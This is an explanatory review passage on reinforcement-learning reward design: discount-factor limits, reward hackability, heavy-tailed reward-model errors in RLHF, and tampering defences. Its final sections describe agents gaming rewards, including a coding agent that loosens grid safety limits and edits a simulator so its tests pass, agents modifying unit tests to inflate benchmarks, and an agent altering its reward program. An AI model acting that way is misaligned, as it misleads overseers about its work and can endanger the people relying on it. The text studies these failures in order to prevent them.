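The slack approach has limits too. It will use the whole slack even for a tiny reduction in harm. It also assumes that side effects are immediate, predictable and not dangerous, and that the agent can observe what causes them. The robot could no longer learn to avoid the rug when the researchers removed the floor type from its observations. In such cases, they suggest that a person change the surroundings instead, for example by moving the rug.

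### Recent checks and automated design

Newer work turns the comparison of outcomes into a score. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures how well a reward function's ranking of possible behaviours agrees with a person's ranking. The paper warns that the score can mislead designers if people's stated preferences don't reflect their real beliefs. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses a score of this kind both for tuning rewards by hand and for learning them.

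Other researchers use language models for the trial and error. In Eureka, REvolve and RF-Agent, for example, the models write reward functions as code and revise them after seeing the results. Work on both manual and automated revision continued in October 2026 with *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* and *ROOT*, which looks for rewards that produce the physical behaviours a user asks for.

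An automated search can try far more rewards than a person can, but if it evaluates them all with one learning algorithm, it can overfit to that algorithm just as people do. Booth and colleagues noted that automated methods usually fix the reward first and tune everything else afterwards, and suggested searching for both together. The designer can also run the parked-car check on a reward function written by a language model, since the check requires only the returns of a few outcomes, though someone still has to think of which outcomes to compare.

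## Why can bounds not be guaranteed in complex environments?

The bound for the corridor robot is exact because its designer knows how far away the office is, what the letter is worth and what else earns reward. In a complex environment, the designer may know none of this. The task reward may also only approximate what the designer wants. A reward learned from data may contain rare but enormous errors, and the agent may find a source of reward that the designer didn't list.

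### No discount factor suits every environment

Suppose that at each step a robot can either accept a reward of 1, which ends the episode, or try to deliver its letter. An attempt succeeds with probability p, which gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode. If it fails, the robot can try again. The environment has only two states, "still trying" and "finished". The value V of trying until it works satisfies V = 100p + γ(1 − p)V, so

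V = 100p / (1 − γ(1 − p))

For p below 0.01, this is more than 1 only if γ exceeds (1 − 100p)/(1 − p).

| p | γ must exceed | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.901 | 10 steps |
| 0.0001 | 0.9901 | 101 steps |
| 0.00001 | 0.99901 | 1,010 steps |

A robot that kept trying would eventually deliver the letter in every row. But for any γ below 1, the optimal robot takes the reward of 1 instead if p is small enough.

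Setting γ extremely close to 1 can fail in other environments. In a second building, the robot can deliver the letter immediately for a reward of 100, or collect 0.1 per step indefinitely. Delivering is better only if 0.1/(1 − γ) is below 100, so γ must be below 0.999. No discount factor works both in this building and in the first one with p = 0.00001.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) proved that every environment with finitely many states and actions has a threshold for γ, the Blackwell discount factor, above which the set of optimal policies no longer changes. In the first building with p = 0.00001, the threshold is 0.99901. In the second it is 0.999, and above it the optimal policy is to collect the side reward forever. The optimal policy may therefore still be the wrong one when γ is above the threshold.

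Grand-Clément and Petrik also derived an upper limit on the threshold. To calculate it, the designer has to know the number of states, the size of the rewards and the precision of the transition probabilities. The limit is also very loose. For the first building with p = 0.00001, it gives an effective horizon of about 2.5 × 10⁸² steps, when 1,010 are enough. They expect tighter limits to be possible for particular environments.

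Testing a few discount factors also can't guarantee which policy is optimal at others. In one of their examples, one action gives a reward of 1 immediately, while another gives 0, then 6, then −8. The second action is worth 6γ − 8γ², which exceeds 1 only when γ is between 0.25 and 0.5. With a longer chain of rewards, they can make the better of two actions switch any number of times, at any discount factors they choose. A designer who finds the same optimal policy at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 can't assume it is also optimal at 0.95.

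### Can the agent measure what the designer doesn't know?

No fixed number of experiments is always enough for an agent to learn the missing probabilities. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows this using pairs of nearly identical environments.

In a robot version of their simplest pair, there are two buttons. With probability p, one button takes the robot to the office and the other drops it into a pit. Otherwise, nothing happens and the robot can press again. The two environments differ only in which button does which. Until the robot has seen a button work, it can only guess. To choose correctly with probability 1 − δ, it needs at least

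log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

presses during training. For a 90 percent chance of choosing correctly, that is 1,609 presses if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the robot doesn't know p, it can't know when it has pressed enough.

Yang and colleagues proved a general version for goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language that can express "eventually reach the office" or "never enter the stairwell". Unless a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the goal has been met, no learner can guarantee near-optimal behaviour in every environment from a number of samples that doesn't depend on these hidden probabilities. "Reach the office within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the office" doesn't. When they ran existing algorithms on the simple pair, the number of samples needed for a 90 percent success rate kept rising as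 p fell.

This theorem concerns learning rather than the size of rewards, but it has a consequence for discount factors. Researchers often train agents on such goals by converting the goals into discounted rewards. Two earlier teams had shown that, for every environment, some setting of the conversion produces the right behaviour. Yang and colleagues point out that this setting depends on the environment's transition probabilities, so nobody can choose one in advance that works for every environment.

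Learning guarantees do exist for ordinary rewards with a fixed γ, because events far beyond the horizon hardly affect the return. For the same reason, the robot in the first building may give up its letter.

A designer who knows more about the environment can regain a guarantee. If p is at least 0.001 in the first building and the side reward in the second is at most 0.1 per step, γ = 0.99 works in both. The guarantee doesn't extend to a third building that combines the two difficulties, because at p = 0.001 trying to deliver is worth 9.1, while collecting 0.1 per step is worth 10.

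Penalty thresholds and weight gaps depend on the environment in the same way. Massiani and colleagues, for instance, proved that a large enough penalty exists for the systems they studied, but the smallest such penalty is often impossible to compute.

### When can two rewards never disagree?

Even in a fully known environment, the reward a designer writes down is usually a proxy that approximates the true reward, which would capture everything they want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when an agent can safely pursue a proxy. They call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Switching from one policy to the other can then raise the proxy return while lowering the true return.

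One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy reward omits the kitchen, it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the owner. If it omits the bedroom too, it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers the reverse.

The first proxy is unhackable only because the robot makes a definite choice of rooms. Suppose it can also act at random. One policy always cleans just the attic, which is worth 1 under both rewards. Another cleans all three rooms 40 percent of the time and otherwise does nothing, which is worth 0.8 under the proxy and 1.2 to the owner. The two rewards now rank these policies in opposite order.

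Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value.

The argument is short when the agent can choose randomly between two policies at the start. If two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, and each reward gives some policies higher returns than others, then some policy is the best under both rewards and another is the worst under both. Mixing these two policies in different proportions gives returns that rise steadily from worst to best. Any other policy has the same return as one of these mixtures under the first reward, and the same return as a possibly different mixture under the second. If the proportions in those two mixtures differed, a mixture halfway between them would be better than the policy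 under one reward and worse under the other, which contradicts the assumption. The proportions must therefore match for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Restricting the policies to a finite set can help. For any finite set of policies that differ in how often they take some action in some state, there is a proxy that never disagrees with the true reward even though the two aren't equivalent, but the designer still has to find it. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly deterministic, is not enough, because infinitely many slightly different policies remain.

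*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is unhackable over two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal under the repaired reward. Moving from the reference policy to the optimal one can't raise the repaired return while lowering the true return. The proof doesn't cover other policies.

Unhackability is also much stricter than the bounds in this field, which concern only the optimal policy. With a polishing reward of 0.5 per step and γ = 0.99, the corridor robot's optimal policy is to deliver the letter, so the reward satisfies the bound. But polishing forever has a return of 50, while a policy that reaches the office 40 percent of the time has a return of only 36.5. The designer prefers the second policy, so the reward is hackable. A robot that is still bad at delivering might therefore learn to polish,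 because delivering would have the higher return only once the robot got better at it.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because some disagreements between rewards involve policies that training would never find. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would give no credit for it. Because hackable rewards don't always lead to hacking, Skalse and colleagues suggest measuring how likely training is to encounter a harmful pair of policies.

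*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a guarantee of this weaker kind. It assumes that the proxy and the true reward are correlated under a starting policy. Its method penalises the agent for visiting states and taking actions much more often than that policy does. With a suitable penalty, optimising the proxy provably improves the true return. In experiments, penalising changes in these frequencies gave better true returns than penalising changes in action probabilities.

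### How much would the designer have to specify?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information about the true reward a safe proxy must contain. It assumes that rewards depend only on outcomes and that the agent can find the best policy for any proxy it receives. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold, which can be no higher than the performance of an agent acting without any knowledge. A robot acting this way, for example, would send random commands to its motors, fall over and do no further harm.

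In their simplest model, each outcome is safe with probability s, and the agent can bring it about with probability a. If the agent must produce a safe outcome with probability at least v, the number of bits the designer has to supply is at least

(1/a) × [v·log₂(v/s) + (1 − v)·log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

The bracket reflects how hard it is to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/a appears because that outcome may be impossible in the actual environment, so the designer also has to specify alternatives.

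With s = 0.001, v = 0.9 and a equal to one in a billion, the result is 8.5 billion bits, or about a gigabyte. That would be a very large set of human judgements, but not an impossible one. But Marklund and colleagues suppose that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, since an outcome in their main example is a coding agent's entire future stream of requests, data and logs. Multiplying that by millions or billions of alternatives gives far more information than anyone could supply.

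Marklund and colleagues' theorem depends heavily on the assumption that outcomes are independent, so learning that one is safe reveals nothing about any other. Real designers rely on similarity between outcomes, so someone who objects to a broken vase doesn't need to object separately for every position of the furniture. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same reward, but the groups are still independent of one another. They argue that the amount of information required would still be enormous, and they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

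They also proved a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy improves on uninformed behaviour if the agent optimises it weakly enough. The theorem requires that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, and it doesn't specify which proxy to use or how much optimisation is safe.

### Errors that are large and rare

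In RLHF, the proxy is a reward model, and its score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error. To limit the effect of these errors, developers usually subtract a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the trained model's answers.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

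Suppose, for example, that training makes answers with errors above a threshold t more common, until they make up a fraction 10/t of all answers. This raises the average score by at least about 10. The table gives the KL divergence when the original chance of an error above t was 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, and when it was e⁻ᵗ, which is light-tailed.

| t | Share of answers above t after training | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
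|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the model can get the same increase in score with almost no penalty by giving extremely overrated answers extremely rarely. Raising the weight on the penalty doesn't help, because the model can choose a higher t. The true quality of its answers hardly changes, because nearly all of them stay the same.

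Light-tailed errors remove this loophole. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are also independent of quality, and quality is light-tailed and unbounded above, then average quality under the optimal policy rises without limit as the designer relaxes the penalty.

Independence between error and quality is a strong assumption, and weaker assumptions that sound sufficient can fail. In one of the paper's examples, quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model makes random errors with a standard deviation of 2 on answers within one unit of average quality, and scores all other answers perfectly. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the answers with the highest scores are almost all mediocre ones with large errors. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore brings the average quality of the selected answers back to 0.

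Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model and 16,000 answers from a chat model with one of them. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched directly for strings with very high scores. Using the highest-scoring string 1 percent of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02, a very small gain for a KL divergence of 13.35. They couldn't search all possible strings, so the models may still have had rarer and larger errors.

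The theorem also shows only that the harmful policies exist, not that training will find them. In earlier experiments, heavy optimisation had made answers worse. Kwa and colleagues attributed this decline to errors that depended on quality, rather than to heavy tails.

A limit on each answer's score prevents the failure, but it may distort the task. Capping a trading program's rewards, for example, gives it no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one. The limit also has to apply to individual scores. If the designer instead applies a sigmoid to the average score, a few overrated answers can bring the result close to its ceiling, and the model then does best by returning to the original model's behaviour everywhere else.

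### Does later work change the result?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, later also found that the tail of the error determines whether pursuing a measure becomes useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) allows the error to depend on the goal, rather than assuming the two are independent. It finds that in some cases a heavy-tailed error drives the expected value of the goal to zero, and that this happens faster when the tail is somewhat lighter. A designer therefore can't assume that less extreme errors always do less harm.

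*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence penalty with one based on the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to answers whose probability has risen sharply. At order 2, the Rényi divergence averages the ratio of new to old probability and then takes the logarithm, whereas the KL divergence averages the logarithms of the ratios. In the heavy-tailed example above, the penalty now increases as the overrated answers become rarer and more extreme, with an order-2 divergence of 9.2 at t = 100, 11.5 at t = 1,000 and 18.4 at t = 1,000,000.

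They proved that a limit on this divergence also limits how far the average score can rise, for a class of tails that includes some heavy ones. The class doesn't include power laws such as 1/t³, although order 2 happens to work for 1/t³. If the chance of an error above t were 1/t^1.5, the order-2 divergence at t = 1,000,000 would be only about 0.1, and the loophole would return. A higher order would close it, but the designer would have to know how heavy the tail was.

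The proof also limits only the proxy score. It doesn't guarantee that the true quality improves.

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and judged its answers with a stronger reward model that they did not use in training. Ordinary reward models appear light-tailed, so the team created heavy tails by raising the size of each training score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. With the KL penalty, the scores from the stronger model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they generally rose and levelled off.

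Zhang and colleagues used the same penalty weight throughout, and the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence at these orders, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty overall. A comparison with larger KL weights would test this. GRPO also scales scores within each group, which changes how strongly an extreme score affects training.

The simplest protection may be to skip training and pick the highest-scoring of n sampled answers. This makes no answer more than n times as likely, so when n is 100, an error that occurred once in a billion answers occurs at most once in ten million.

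### Rewards that nobody listed

Suppose the corridor robot's polishing reward is 0.5 per step, well below the limit of 0.91 at γ = 0.99. Thirty steps away is a service panel where the robot could change how the program counts its rewards. If the altered program then records a reward of u at every step, going there is worth 0.99³⁰ × u/(1 − 0.99), which exceeds the 91.4 for delivering the letter when u is above about 1.24. The bound doesn't account for the panel because the designer never considered it. A robot that hasn't discovered the panel will pass every test, so the designer will have no reason to revise the calculation.

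In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. Skalse and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues tested deliberately flawed rewards in 2022 and found hacking in 5 of 9 settings. In some cases, the true return rose with the proxy at first and then collapsed suddenly, so steady improvement early in training did not guarantee good results later.

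Marklund and colleagues describe how this could happen with a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The agent earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. A designer could forbid either trick after learning of it, but Marklund and colleagues worry that there are too many possible tricks to list beforehand.

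Agents have already done something similar on a smaller scale. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Zhong and colleagues that agents modified unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works, to improve their benchmark results.

An agent might also try to find out how its work is scored. That knowledge earns no reward by itself, so a designer would be unlikely to list it as a side reward, but it becomes valuable if the agent can use it to score higher later. If an agent learned in training to pursue whatever its grader rewards, bounding a few known side rewards wouldn't cover those the agent had yet to discover.

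A capable agent could interfere with the program that computes its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through particular sequences of moves. An agent that found the bug might be able to set its own score. They thought that agents at the time mostly couldn't tamper seriously, but expected the problem to become more common as agents improved.

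Some defences don't require a list of every reward source. Everitt and colleagues looked for designs that give an agent no incentive to interfere with the process that produces its reward. In one design, the agent evaluates possible futures with its current reward function. The corridor robot would then gain nothing by altering the program, because its current reward function gives no credit for the inflated numbers the altered program would record.

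If the assumptions about cause and effect hold, this protection doesn't weaken as the agent becomes more capable. But it covers only tampering, so an agent with this design would still polish forever if its current reward function made polishing worth more than delivering the letter.

An ordinary bound can exclude that failure. At 0.5 per step, polishing forever is worth 50 whether or not the robot has discovered the service panel, provided it can't change the polishing reward itself. If a trained robot can reliably reach the office but stops delivering letters, its designer can rule out polishing as the more rewarding choice and look for another source.
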